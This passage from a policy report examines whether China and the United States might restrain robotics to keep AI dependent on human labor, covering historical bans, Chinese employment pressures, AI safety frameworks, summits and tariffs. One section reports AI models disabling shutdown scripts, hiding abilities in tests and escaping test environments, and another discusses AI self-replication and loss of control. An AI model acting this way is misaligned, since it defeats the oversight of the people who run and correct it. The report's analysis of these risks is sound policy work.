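Every state in the table had substitutes for the technology it gave up, so substitutes alone cannot explain why some of these decisions lasted and others did not. Japan's rulers had swords and plenty of old guns, the United States had nuclear weapons, Finland had artillery and anti-vehicle mines, and Germany had coal, wind and imports. States may need a substitute before they will give up a technology, but Finland's substitutes did not keep its mine ban in place.

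Distance from a rival also matters, but Japan's isolation makes its effect look simpler than it is. Finland joined the mine treaty despite bordering Russia, and left after an attack came to seem more likely. The United States kept its ban on germ weapons during the Cold War, even though it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. So a state can continue to forgo a technology despite having a rival, provided that it has another way to protect itself against whatever the rival might do.

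By these tests, limits on all robots would be fragile. Robots add to a country's wealth and, in a long war, to its military production, and China and the United States see each other as rivals. Limits on a few uses would be more likely to last while people can still do the work nearly as well. But the substitute for robots is human workers, who are becoming scarcer in China as its population ages. Germany was luckier, because its substitutes became cheaper during the phase-out.

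### How closely the cases resemble robotics

Robots are profitable, used in many industries and improving quickly. None of the five technologies had all three of these features when the state gave it up. Governments were the only important customers for germ weapons, mines and anti-satellite missiles, so a government could give them up mostly by changing what it bought. To slow robotics, it would have to deny robots to thousands of companies that want to buy them.

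German reactors come closest to robots in economic importance, but reactor technology was not improving much. New reactors in Europe had become more expensive, and a country that stopped building them was not falling further behind each year. A few large companies owned all 17 German reactors, and the government could negotiate with them and paid them about €2.4 billion in compensation. Robots have far more owners, and many of them could move production abroad, whereas the reactor owners could not move their power stations.

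Biological weapons are the best warning about giving up a technology that is still improving. Nixon gave them up in 1969 based on what they could do then. Within a few years, genetic engineering raised the prospect of more useful ones, which attracted Soviet planners. A government that limited humanoid robots now would also be basing its decision on what they can currently do, which includes little factory work, and it would face more pressure to lift the limit each time they improved.

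Japanese gun control was closer to narrow restraint than to the complete renunciation that Perrin described. The government let people who needed guns keep them but limited how they could use them. This worked well for about two centuries, helped by severe punishments and by villages that wanted to keep the peace. But the guns could still kill people, and when armed gangs spread in the countryside in the nineteenth century, villagers used their farm guns against the gangs, with encouragement from officials. Dexterous robots licensed for a single job would have the same weakness, because an AI that took control of them could use them for something else.

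### Which cases people remember

These five cases are a poor sample because they are well known. Historians may be less likely to write about a technology that stayed abandoned than one that came back, because nothing dramatic happens when a technology stays abandoned. Suppose, hypothetically, that states gave up 100 technologies, of which 60 stayed abandoned and 40 came back after a crisis. If historians wrote about 6 of the 60 and 20 of the 40, restraint would seem to last 23% of the time, when the true figure was 60%.

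Correcting for this bias would only slightly help the case for slowing robots. Most of the forgotten successes probably involved technologies that few people wanted. Counting them would raise the overall success rate without showing that a state can give up something as valuable as robots.

Attractive stories can also make restraint look easier than it was. Enomoto found that Perrin's account kept spreading in English long after Japanese historians had refuted it, because both sides of the American gun debate could use it. Supporters of gun control cited it as an example of success, while David Kopel, a National Rifle Association member, cited it as evidence that such control depends on an unfree society.

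Cheating causes a similar error because it can stay hidden for years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning germ weapons but secretly violated it, so a list of successful bans drawn up in 1985 might have wrongly included it among the countries that had given them up.

A fairer sample would include every technology that a government valued highly when it decided to give it up, whatever happened afterward. Examples include guns in Japan and nuclear reactors in Germany. The Japanese limits held until a stronger foreign power arrived, and Germany finished closing its reactors only in 2023. These cases are too few and too different to give a success rate for robots.

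## Pressures inside China that slow or speed automation

China might slow its automation for domestic reasons, for example if robots put too many people out of work. Other countries that paused their own robots would then fall less far behind.

### Who is out of work

Urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in the first ten months of 2026, slightly below the government's target of about 5.5%, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall in October* (2026). In August the rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9%, the joint highest since statisticians adopted the current method, according to Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026). New graduates start looking for work in summer, and by October the rate had fallen to 17.2%, according to the financial site East Money (2026). For people aged 30 to 59 it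 was 3.9%.

Factory robots are probably not the main reason graduates struggle to find work, since most graduates are not looking for production-line jobs. In October, rural migrants, who staff many factories, had an unemployment rate of 4.8%, and company employees worked an average of 48.3 hours a week, according to official data reported by Guo (2026). A government worried about young people's jobs therefore has more reason to slow AI in offices than robots in factories.

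### What robots have done to Chinese workers

Some workers have still lost their jobs to robots. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, followed 7,098 wage earners outside farming through a national household survey between 2010 and 2016. They could not tell who worked near a robot, so they estimated each city's exposure. For each industry, they multiplied its share of the city's workers in 2000 by the number of robots per thousand workers in that industry nationwide, then added up the results. For example, if 20% of a city's workers made cars and 10% made electronics, and those industries had 10 and 5 robots per thousand workers nationwide, the two industries would give the city an exposure of 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 robots per thousand workers.

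A boom in one industry could increase both hiring and robot purchases, which would hide any harm from the robots. The economists therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in nine European countries to isolate the effect of better technology. They also compared each person across years, so fixed differences between people could not explain the results.

When exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its typical variation across cities and years), a worker's chance of having a job fell by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81%. The drop was largest for less educated and older workers.

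| Workers | Change in the chance of having a job, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | −5.4 |
| Middle school or less | −7.2 |
| Three-year college degree or more | no significant change |
| Aged 16 to 24 | −3.7 |
| Aged 25 to 44 | −4.1 |
| Aged 45 to 59 | −6.9 |

People who kept their jobs earned about 8% less per hour but worked 8% longer, so their yearly pay hardly changed. Today's long working week may therefore reflect pressure from robots as well as a labor shortage. Participation in technical training rose by about a quarter, almost entirely among workers under 45, while some older workers retired early. In an earlier version of the study (2022), the economists found that households borrowed 10% more and had 1% fewer children, which would eventually worsen the labor shortage.

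Other research is more favorable to robots. *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?* (Ma, Yu and Zhang, 2025) covers the same years, when growth in China's manufacturing exports fell from about 30% a year to −7%. Places that had imported more robots lost slightly fewer jobs in the slump, apparently because their companies sold more at home. Xiao Ting and two colleagues found that from 2015 to 2023, a 1% fall in robot prices raised a company's employment by 0.008%, according to a summary by Jiangxi University of Finance and Economics. At that rate, halving the price of robots would increase employment by about half a percent.

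These studies measure different things. Giuntella and colleagues followed individuals, some of whom lost work even if a company elsewhere was hiring. Xiao's team measured employment at companies, which can grow by taking customers from rivals, though their provincial figures also show a gain in employment. All three studies suggest that educated workers do better than other workers, and Xiao's team found that cheaper robots reduced production-line jobs. None covers the past two years, when Chinese factories installed almost 650,000 robots.

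Fear of unrest could either slow or speed automation. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that falling exports led to more strikes, so an official who feared unrest in an exporting city might want more robots to keep its factories in business.

### Taxi drivers and the courts

In the summer of 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against the several hundred driverless taxis that the technology company Baidu was running there at much lower fares. One taxi company asked officials to limit the driverless taxis, and the dispute spread widely online. The service still grew. Baidu reported about 900,000 rides across all its cities in the second quarter of 2024 and 3.1 million in the third quarter of 2025.

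Individual employees have had more success. In Hangzhou, a financial technology company gave the work of an employee called Zhou to AI language models and offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Zhou won at arbitration, and the company then lost in a district court and on appeal.

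Chinese law allows dismissal if a major change in circumstances makes a contract impossible to carry out. According to WYSU, the appeal court found that replacement by AI did not meet this condition, and that the company was not downsizing or in difficulty. An arbitration panel in Beijing had earlier reached a similar conclusion about a man who collected map data. *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou court ordered the company to pay more than 260,000 yuan (about $38,000).

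Zhou had earned 25,000 yuan a month, so the award was worth less than a year's pay. Such awards make sudden dismissals more expensive, but a company that expects to save a salary every year can afford them. The rulings also don't protect people a factory never hires. A company can avoid dismissals by installing robots as older workers retire or short contracts expire.

### The 2026 guidelines on AI and jobs

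The strongest official restraint on automation so far is a set of guidelines on AI and employment, issued in October 2026 by the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet. Under the guidelines, officials should be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of AI in labor-intensive industries. Companies that introduce AI on a large scale should consider an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers and help them find other jobs. If an AI project needs market-access approval and could eliminate many jobs, reviewers must also assess that risk. For other projects, they assess it as circumstances allow.

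China's guidelines on promoting employment amid AI advances do not mention robots or limit their number. They mostly encourage companies and set no penalties for ignoring the advice. They also promote AI throughout industry and farming. More than 30% of manufacturers with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

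Commentators in the state press deny that this holds back technology. Shen Wei, a university lecturer, wrote in China Youth Daily (2026) that the aim was to arrange the order and timing of automation so that job losses would not come all at once. A professor at Renmin University made the same point in China Education Daily (2026), adding that uncontrolled job losses would create enormous resistance to development.

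Under the guidelines, AI goes first into jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) named mining, work at height and emergency rescue as priorities, according to Yicai (2026). This approach is humane, and a study described in VoxChina's *Robots as Guardians* found that robots had made Chinese workplaces safer. The study used three separate measures of safety because officials have reasons to manipulate accident reports.

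These priorities are backwards, though, for anyone who wants AI to stay physically dependent on people. AI depends far more on miners and power-line repair crews than on people who sew shirts. China could protect tens of millions of jobs in labor-intensive industries and still automate the work that keeps AI running.

### A brake on waste

The NDRC's November 2025 warning about humanoid robots was also narrower than it sounded. Its spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that more than 150 companies were making humanoids and that the industry had to balance "the speed of growth against the risk of bubbles", quoted in Capital Brief's *China warns of bubble risk in humanoid robot sector*. She was concerned that a flood of similar robots would squeeze out real research, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Warns of Bubble Risks in Booming Humanoid Robots Arena* (2025). Fortune reported that the government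 would meanwhile support robot training and testing sites and speed up work on core technologies.

If the NDRC succeeded in reducing the number of robot makers, China might still produce just as many robots. According to Counterpoint, AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three-quarters of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026. A hundred of the smallest Chinese makers could close with little effect on output, and their engineers and suppliers would be free to work for the leaders. World shipments in those six months were higher than in the whole of 2025, so the NDRC's warning has not visibly slowed the industry.

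The wider campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for competition so fierce that hardly anyone makes a profit, works in a similar way. Since 2024 China's leaders have urged companies to stop selling below cost and local governments to stop backing surplus factories. Fewer new factories would need fewer robots. But a car maker that can no longer sell at a loss has to lower its costs, and robots are one way to do that. Car makers were among the campaign's main targets in 2025, yet Xinhua reported that they installed 38% more robots than the year before, a record for the industry.

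Debt leaves poorer cities with less to spend on robot subsidies. In November 2024 the central government approved a 10 trillion yuan program to refinance local governments' hidden debts. But the largest robot clusters are in places such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, which can borrow and tax more easily than most. If debt forces poorer cities out of the competition, the result may again be less duplication.

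### An aging workforce and ambitious officials

The pressure to automate comes mainly from China's aging workforce. The population aged 16 to 59 fell from about 920 million at the end of 2013 to 858 million at the end of 2024. The average migrant worker is now 43.3 years old, and a record 32% are over 50, according to Caixin Global's *China's Rural Migrant Workers Age as Shift to Services Weighs on Pay* (2026). That 32% is about 96 million people, and many will retire within ten or fifteen years. The government began raising the retirement age in 2025, which will only delay the loss of these workers.

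Also, fewer people are willing to travel far for work. The number of migrants working outside their home province fell by 750,000 in 2025, to 67.65 million, according to the National Bureau of Statistics (2026). The number of migrant workers in eastern China, where much of the export industry is, grew by only 0.1%.

Wages give less support to the idea of a severe labor shortage. Migrant workers earned an average of 5,075 yuan a month in 2025, only 2.3% more than a year earlier, according to the Hunan government's *Income of China's Migrant Workers Continues to Grow in 2025* (2026). Employers who were very short of workers would normally raise pay faster, although the shift to low-paid service jobs pulls down the average. At this wage, an AgiBot humanoid costing about 210,000 yuan would take 3.4 years to pay for itself if it did one person's job for one shift a day, or half that if it worked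 two shifts, not counting electricity and repairs. Low wages still discourage employers from automating many jobs that robots do badly.

Local officials have career reasons to favor robots. The Communist Party promotes them partly for growth and for carrying out national priorities, and Xi Jinping called for a robot revolution in 2014. Giuntella and colleagues cite a report that Zhejiang province replaced two million workers with robots between 2013 and 2015. Provincial leaders are unlikely to publicize such a number if they think it will hurt their careers. In 2025 Xi complained that provinces were all choosing the same few industries, including AI and electric cars. Officials are also responsible for keeping people employed, but with unemployment below the national target, few have to choose between jobs and automation yet.

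For now the pressures to automate are stronger than the restraints. The restraints mostly affect how companies dismiss people and which companies survive, while aging limits how many workers a factory can find. None of the restraints comes from concern about losing control of AI, so the government would have no reason to keep them if it solved its employment problem. The balance could change if robots began to replace workers faster than they retire. China has about 123 million manufacturing workers, so losing even 5% of those jobs a year would put about 6 million people out of work annually, which the government would find much harder to manage than a few lawsuits over dismissals.

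### What a real slowdown would look like

It would take more than one bad year for robot sales to show that China was deliberately slowing automation. Its installations fell about 5% in 2023 and then recovered. Japan's and Germany's fell in 2025, though neither government was trying to slow robots down. Under the International Federation of Robotics' forecast, Chinese factories would install 372,000 to 389,000 robots in 2026. Several years of installations well below the forecast path, without a recession or a slump in car or electronics sales, would be better evidence.

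The number of robots would keep growing even if installations fell steeply. The federation assumes that a robot lasts 12 years, so by 2028 it will count as scrapped the about 96,500 robots that Chinese factories installed in 2016. Factories could cut purchases by more than 70% from the 2025 level and still have more robots at the end of 2028 than at the start. Robot density, the number of robots per worker, would be a misleading guide to this growth because it rises when workers retire, even if nobody buys a robot.

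If the October guidelines work, installations should weaken first where factories employ many people for simple tasks, so the breakdown by industry would show more than the national total. Clothing and food fit that description, but they buy few robots. Halving installations everywhere outside electronics, cars, and metal and machinery would cut the national total by only 14%, less than it grew in 2025. Electronics is the most useful industry to track, because it employs many assemblers and buys 27% of China's new robots.

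The first full year under the guidelines is 2027, and the federation will probably not publish its count for that year until September 2028. China's statistics bureau reports robot production every month, but that figure includes exports, so it could keep rising on orders from abroad even while Chinese factories buy fewer robots.

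## What Chinese officials and experts say about the risks

A joint limit on robots would be easier to negotiate if China already saw a danger it shared with other countries. Chinese officials have written about AI escaping human control since at least 2024, and their warnings have become more specific. They have written much less about robots, and apparently nothing about keeping AI dependent on human labor.

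### Loss of control in state documents

The main official texts are three AI safety frameworks, published by a national standards committee, one each September since 2024, under the guidance of China's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the drafters of the first framework could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 framework added that such an AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival.

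*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the second framework as a guide to what China's technical experts and policy advisers think. The framework is weaker evidence of what the country's leaders think, but Xi Jinping has since used similar language, telling a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) reports that some AI models have already disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, hidden their abilities during tests, or broken out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. The last example closely matches a July 2026 incident described in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a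 site that hosts AI models. The framework also says that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether its progress outruns their control.

The same document makes innovation in AI its first priority and promises developers room for error in supervised trials. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. Another line calls for research on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks, which is more encouraging for anyone seeking joint restraint.

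The frameworks are guidance rather than law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said on state television that regulators could still use the new one to judge companies (Hangzhou Net, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* ["AI safety governance, upgraded again!"], 2026). In May 2026, the internet regulator and other bodies issued more specific guidelines for AI agents. Under these, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behavior, and leave the final decision to the user. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI.

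China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, from July 2025, similarly promotes AI in manufacturing, healthcare and farming while calling for risk assessments and international cooperation on safety.

### What the documents say about robots

Framework 3.0 lists the risks of embodied AI separately, which Wen explained by saying that what AI agents do online now has consequences in the physical world. It warns that poor light, obstacles or deliberate interference can mislead sensors, and that bad decisions and faulty hardware in factories, operating rooms and traffic could disrupt production, injure people and cause physical damage. It also warns that people could become emotionally dependent on humanlike robots, and that nobody would be clearly responsible for accidents.

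The most serious risk on the list is that one failed or hacked robot in a warehouse or on a production line could disrupt the others and paralyze the whole system. This resembles the mass hijacking that RAND's researchers fear. The risk could justify rules that keep fleets separate or limit remote commands, but a country could follow such rules without limiting how many robots it installs.

"Human control" in these texts means that people can supervise an AI and overrule it, not that the AI depends on their labor. Staff run the Ansteel ore plant from a distant control room, so it would meet this standard even though it hardly needs human labor. If people lost control of a fully automated economy, they could no longer stop it by refusing to work.

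MIIT, the industry ministry, gave safety one paragraph in its 2023 humanoid guidelines. In January 2026, its research academy, CAICT, published a broader report on AI safety, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance"). The report argues that the industry can achieve high-quality, lasting growth only if it builds safety in. On this view, safety makes faster adoption possible, so MIIT would probably respond to a warning about dangerous robots by asking for better robots rather than fewer.

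### Experts with official ties

The most direct Chinese attempt to govern humanoids came from Shanghai, where five organizations, including the Shanghai Law Society and a state-backed humanoid innovation center, published guidelines in July 2024. Under the guidelines, makers should ensure that their humanoids protect human dignity and do not threaten human security. The guidelines also call for risk warnings, emergency response systems and user training, and support international cooperation on governance. They are meant to make products safer and do not propose a smaller industry, which is unsurprising because an industry body and a robot developer helped write them.

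A year later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, published *具身智能安全* (2025) ("The safety of embodied AI"), a report on a meeting of more than 20 academic and industry experts. They were thinking of robots that combine a Chinese language model such as DeepSeek's with a body from Unitree. Attackers could target the robot's hardware, software, algorithms or data, and could injure people as well as steal information. The experts agreed on some first principles of protection, but their main fear was a person misusing a robot, not an AI that no longer needed people.

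Some people at official institutions are more alarmed. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials, argues in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025) ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance") that China should design its rules to prevent an AI version of the Chernobyl disaster. He wants safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and backup systems. His argument is about AI in general, but human crews who could run a power station by hand would fit among those backups.

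"Loss of control" can also mean different things to different Chinese experts. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University, found no established definition in Chinese writing about AI. The phrase can mean that a machine stops following its rules or that people can no longer manage the machine. A factory robot that swings its arm at the wrong moment fits the first meaning, while the argument for physical dependence concerns the second. Two governments could therefore sign an agreement to prevent loss of control while planning for different dangers.

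### Scientists who warn of extreme risks

Several well-known Chinese scientists share the fears of Western AI safety researchers. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Xue Lan, a governance scholar there, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024) with Bengio, Hinton and others. The article warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three have gone further than official policy, though none is fully independent of the state. They all work at state institutions, and Xue has led a government advisory committee on AI.

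Yao also helped lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed several red lines. One was that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human "approval and assistance".

The word "assistance" comes closer to making AI physically dependent on humans than anything in the official texts. The scientists were writing about AI systems that copy themselves or create new ones, not about chip plants, but if governments applied the same rule to hardware, AI could not expand its own supply of chips and robots without human help. A rule that required only approval would be much weaker, because AI might need nothing more from humans after a single approval.

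Chinese companies have begun to test for some of these dangers. Thorbecke cites an analysis that found developers published a safety report with only about 31 of 857 Chinese model releases (3.6%) between 2021 and September 2026. Since then, Tencent has published outside evaluations of severe risks from its latest model, and DeepSeek has paid a third party to assess whether one of its models could escape human control. A laboratory linked to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control. None of these tests appears to measure how much physical work an AI could do without people.

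### Humanoids in military writing

In July 2025 PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, published an article by Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang on the legal and moral problems of humanoid soldiers. They warned that faulty robots could kill indiscriminately, which would lead to legal charges and moral condemnation. They also thought humanoid soldiers would plainly break the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, that a robot may not injure a human. They proposed revising Asimov's laws and requiring military humanoids to obey people and limit their use of force.

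An army newspaper would be unlikely to print the article if commanders considered the subject closed, although the article does not set policy. Its concerns are robots that disobey orders or kill unlawfully. An obedient humanoid that repaired tanks or power lines would raise neither problem, yet it would do more to end AI's physical dependence on people than one that carried a rifle. These concerns could support a treaty on armed humanoids, but such a treaty would not cover factory robots.

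In September 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy representative at the United Nations, urged governments to avoid miscalculation and an arms race by being cautious with military AI.

### The 2026 talks with the United States

Xi and President Trump discussed AI at the White House on September 24, 2026. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi said both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, and Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". They agreed to begin a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said they would call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

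A channel for incidents can help only after something has gone wrong, and only if the other government answers. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line during the 2023 spy balloon crisis. A channel would not limit the number of robots, but it could still be useful if the two governments agreed to report failures that spread through groups of robots, since Chinese drafters already count these as a safety risk.

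Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. In one line on AI in its account of the meeting, China called for closer communication and for keeping AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but did not describe them. On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

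Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks recorded this military agreement. Its scope is also uncertain. Thorbecke quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is narrower than all military decisions. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck might break a pledge covering all military decisions but not one limited to major actions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

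Even the broader version would have little effect on industry, because both countries could automate every arms factory as long as a person took part in decisions about using the weapons.

### Sincere concern or diplomacy

If China's warnings served only diplomacy, they would probably appear mainly in speeches to foreigners and place no burden on Chinese companies. Some evidence does suggest a diplomatic purpose. Framework 3.0 came with a full English translation, which Thorbecke thinks was meant for Western readers, and its complaint about export controls supports China's position in trade disputes. Talking about human control also makes Beijing look responsible compared with an American president who resists regulation.

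On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay proposing to slow the development of the most advanced AI. The Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). It also argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI, Anadolu Ajansı reported.

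This reaction is weaker evidence about China's sincerity than it seems. According to BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026), Amodei also wanted the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, which the Chinese foreign ministry would have opposed however much it feared AI. Nobody has tested how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that put equal limits on both countries. Framework 3.0 appeared two days after the essay but was probably not a reply, since the committee had also published the two earlier versions in September.

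There are better reasons to think the concern is at least partly real. In 2024, two years before the summits, a committee document meant to guide Chinese developers described AI seeking power. The agent guidelines place duties on Chinese companies. As Thorbecke points out, the Communist Party also has a selfish reason to fear an AI it cannot control, and this reason would remain even if the diplomacy failed.

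Some Chinese developers have also made modest sacrifices for safety. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model, and Zhipu released a model in stages after security reviews. But Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "feel the risks" that worry Americans.

The government has not made any comparable sacrifice in robotics. In the same years as these warnings, it helped humanoid makers find factory sites, data and customers, and industrial robot installations reached a record. Its fear of losing control of AI may still be sincere. Officials who think of control as the power to give orders and switch machines off would see no contradiction in buying more robots. They would see one only if they accepted the argument from physical dependence, and there is little sign that anyone has presented it to them.

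### Whether any official text proposes slowing robots

No official Chinese text seems to propose slowing robotics to make AI safer. The closest is the October 2026 guidance on AI and employment, but its purpose is to protect jobs.

Supporters of joint restraint could still start with what Chinese drafters have written. The AI in the committee's 2024 scenario could not keep copying itself for long without new hardware, so its need for human workers would limit it. Joint restraint would then be an extra safeguard against a danger China already recognizes.

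Who makes the proposal may matter as much as its wording. Chinese officials tend to treat American calls for a slowdown as attempts to hold their country back, and China leads in robotics. The proposal would be more credible coming from Yao and his colleagues, and the research on catastrophic risks that Framework 3.0 calls for would give them an official reason to raise the issue. Beijing also prefers a UN-led process, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns* (2026). UN talks would include Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose robot makers an agreement would need to cover, but would be slower than talks between two governments.

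## How the United States and its allies have responded

If the United States or its allies asked China to slow robotics, Chinese officials would probably look first at what those governments were doing at home. From 2024 to the end of 2026, the United States and its allies mostly treated China's lead as a reason to get more robots of their own. Some of their measures promote robotics through funding and national plans. Others protect domestic makers from imports, or keep out machines that a foreign government might use to spy or cause damage.

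| Measure | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US investigation of robot and machinery imports | Protection | Threat found in October 2026; talks before any tariffs |
| US ban on new foreign-made mobile robots | Security and protection | In force since July 2026 |
| American Security Robotics Act | Security | Proposed |
| National Commission on Robotics Act | Promotion | Proposed |
| US executive order on robotics | Promotion | Reported as under consideration |
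| South Korea's K-Humanoid Alliance | Promotion | Began in April 2025 |
| Japan's funding for physical AI | Promotion | In the 2026 budget |
| EU Apply AI strategy | Promotion | Adopted in October 2025 |
| Robotics Institute Germany | Promotion | Began in 2024 |

### The American investigation of robot imports

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department opened an investigation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public about the "current, projected, and optimal demand" for robots and industrial machinery. The next question, about domestic production, suggests that the bureau was worried about a shortage, although the word "optimal" left room to argue that a country could have too many robots.

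The department had 270 days to report, and the law firm White & Case expected in *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery* that tariffs could follow by spring 2026. The report came late. President Trump wrote in an October 28 proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), that he had received it within the past 90 days, which means no earlier than the end of July.

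The Commerce Department found that robot imports threatened national security, but Trump imposed no tariffs. Stan (2026), in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the US Trade Representative must instead negotiate with trading partners of their choice and update the president within 180 days. If the talks fail, Trump could impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or create incentives for new American factories, according to Yicai.

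The White House justified this by pointing out that the country needs robots and machinery to build aircraft, tanks, ships and munitions, and that all 16 of its critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, use them. The proclamation treats robots in power stations as a reason to secure the supply, while someone who wanted AI to stay physically dependent on people would see them as a reason for caution.

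Trump had several possible reasons to delay tariffs. Phoenix noted that the delay pushed any decision past the November midterm elections, in which the cost of living was the main issue, and that critics had warned of higher equipment prices for the manufacturers he wanted to help. Yam News reported that this was the third time in about three months that he had chosen talks after such an investigation, following the cases of wind turbines and commercial aircraft. He treated drones more harshly, and ABC News' *Trump signs proclamations imposing new drone tariffs* (2026) reported immediate action against them in August.

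Tariffs on robots would also hit the wrong countries. In a comment to the investigation, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, attributed the American trade deficit in industrial robots mainly to specialization by close allies. It said Japan, Germany and South Korea became leaders in the industry while the United States underinvested (FDD, 2025).

Robot companies took the decision as a promise of help. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics told reporters it strongly suggested the government would support a domestic supply chain. Ash Sharma of the research firm Interact Analysis thought it showed where policy was heading, even without a tariff.

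### Tariffs as an unintended brake

A tariff makes robots more expensive, so some factories will buy fewer or wait. Suppose an imported robot costs $50,000, its surrounding equipment costs another $50,000, and together they save the owner $40,000 a year. Without a tariff, the owner would recover the cost in two and a half years. A 15% tariff on the robot alone would add $7,500 and about ten weeks. A 25% tariff on both the robot and the equipment would add $25,000 and seven and a half months.

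American tariffs on metals offer some evidence that such costs matter. In April 2026 Trump set a 25% duty on many goods made largely of steel, aluminum or copper, with a temporary lower rate of 15% for fixed industrial machinery and power equipment, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. Two months later he cut the rate from 25% to 15% for certain farm and other equipment and set a 10% rate for some foreign machines made mostly of American metal, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Modifies Section 232 Tariffs on Aluminum, Copper and Steel Imports* (2026). The cuts last until the end of 2027.

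The U.S. government eased its tariffs on some equipment used by American factories. The stated reason was that these machines "serve an important role in productive domestic economic activity", as quoted in the National Association of Manufacturers' *President Trump Adjusts Section 232 Metal Tariffs*. This is indirect evidence about robots, because the tariff lists cover many kinds of machinery.

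Tariffs have not obviously slowed the adoption of robots in the United States. American factories installed 12% more robots in 2025, when tariffs were sharply higher, though they might have installed even more without the tariffs. Even a tariff that cut American installations by 10% would reduce the global total by only about 3,850 robots a year, or 0.6%, and manufacturers could sell some of those robots elsewhere.

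A tariff on machine tools might slow robotics more, because robot makers need these machines to produce parts. The investigation covers machining centers, grinders and presses as well as robots. Sun (2026), in *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?*, calculates that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it used in 2025. If demand stayed constant, American output would have to grow by at least 63% to replace those imports. Sun could not confirm that any American company builds small gear grinders in volume. Precision gearboxes for humanoids are already scarce, so a tariff on the grinders could hold back the robot industry that the government wants to protect.

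Over a longer period, tariffs could speed up American robotics rather than slow it. They are meant to bring production home, and FANUC, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have already announced investments in American factories. If these succeed, the United States will be able to build robots faster than before. Tariffs are therefore a poor way to slow robotics for safety, since they stop working once domestic makers catch up.

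### The ban on new foreign-made mobile robots

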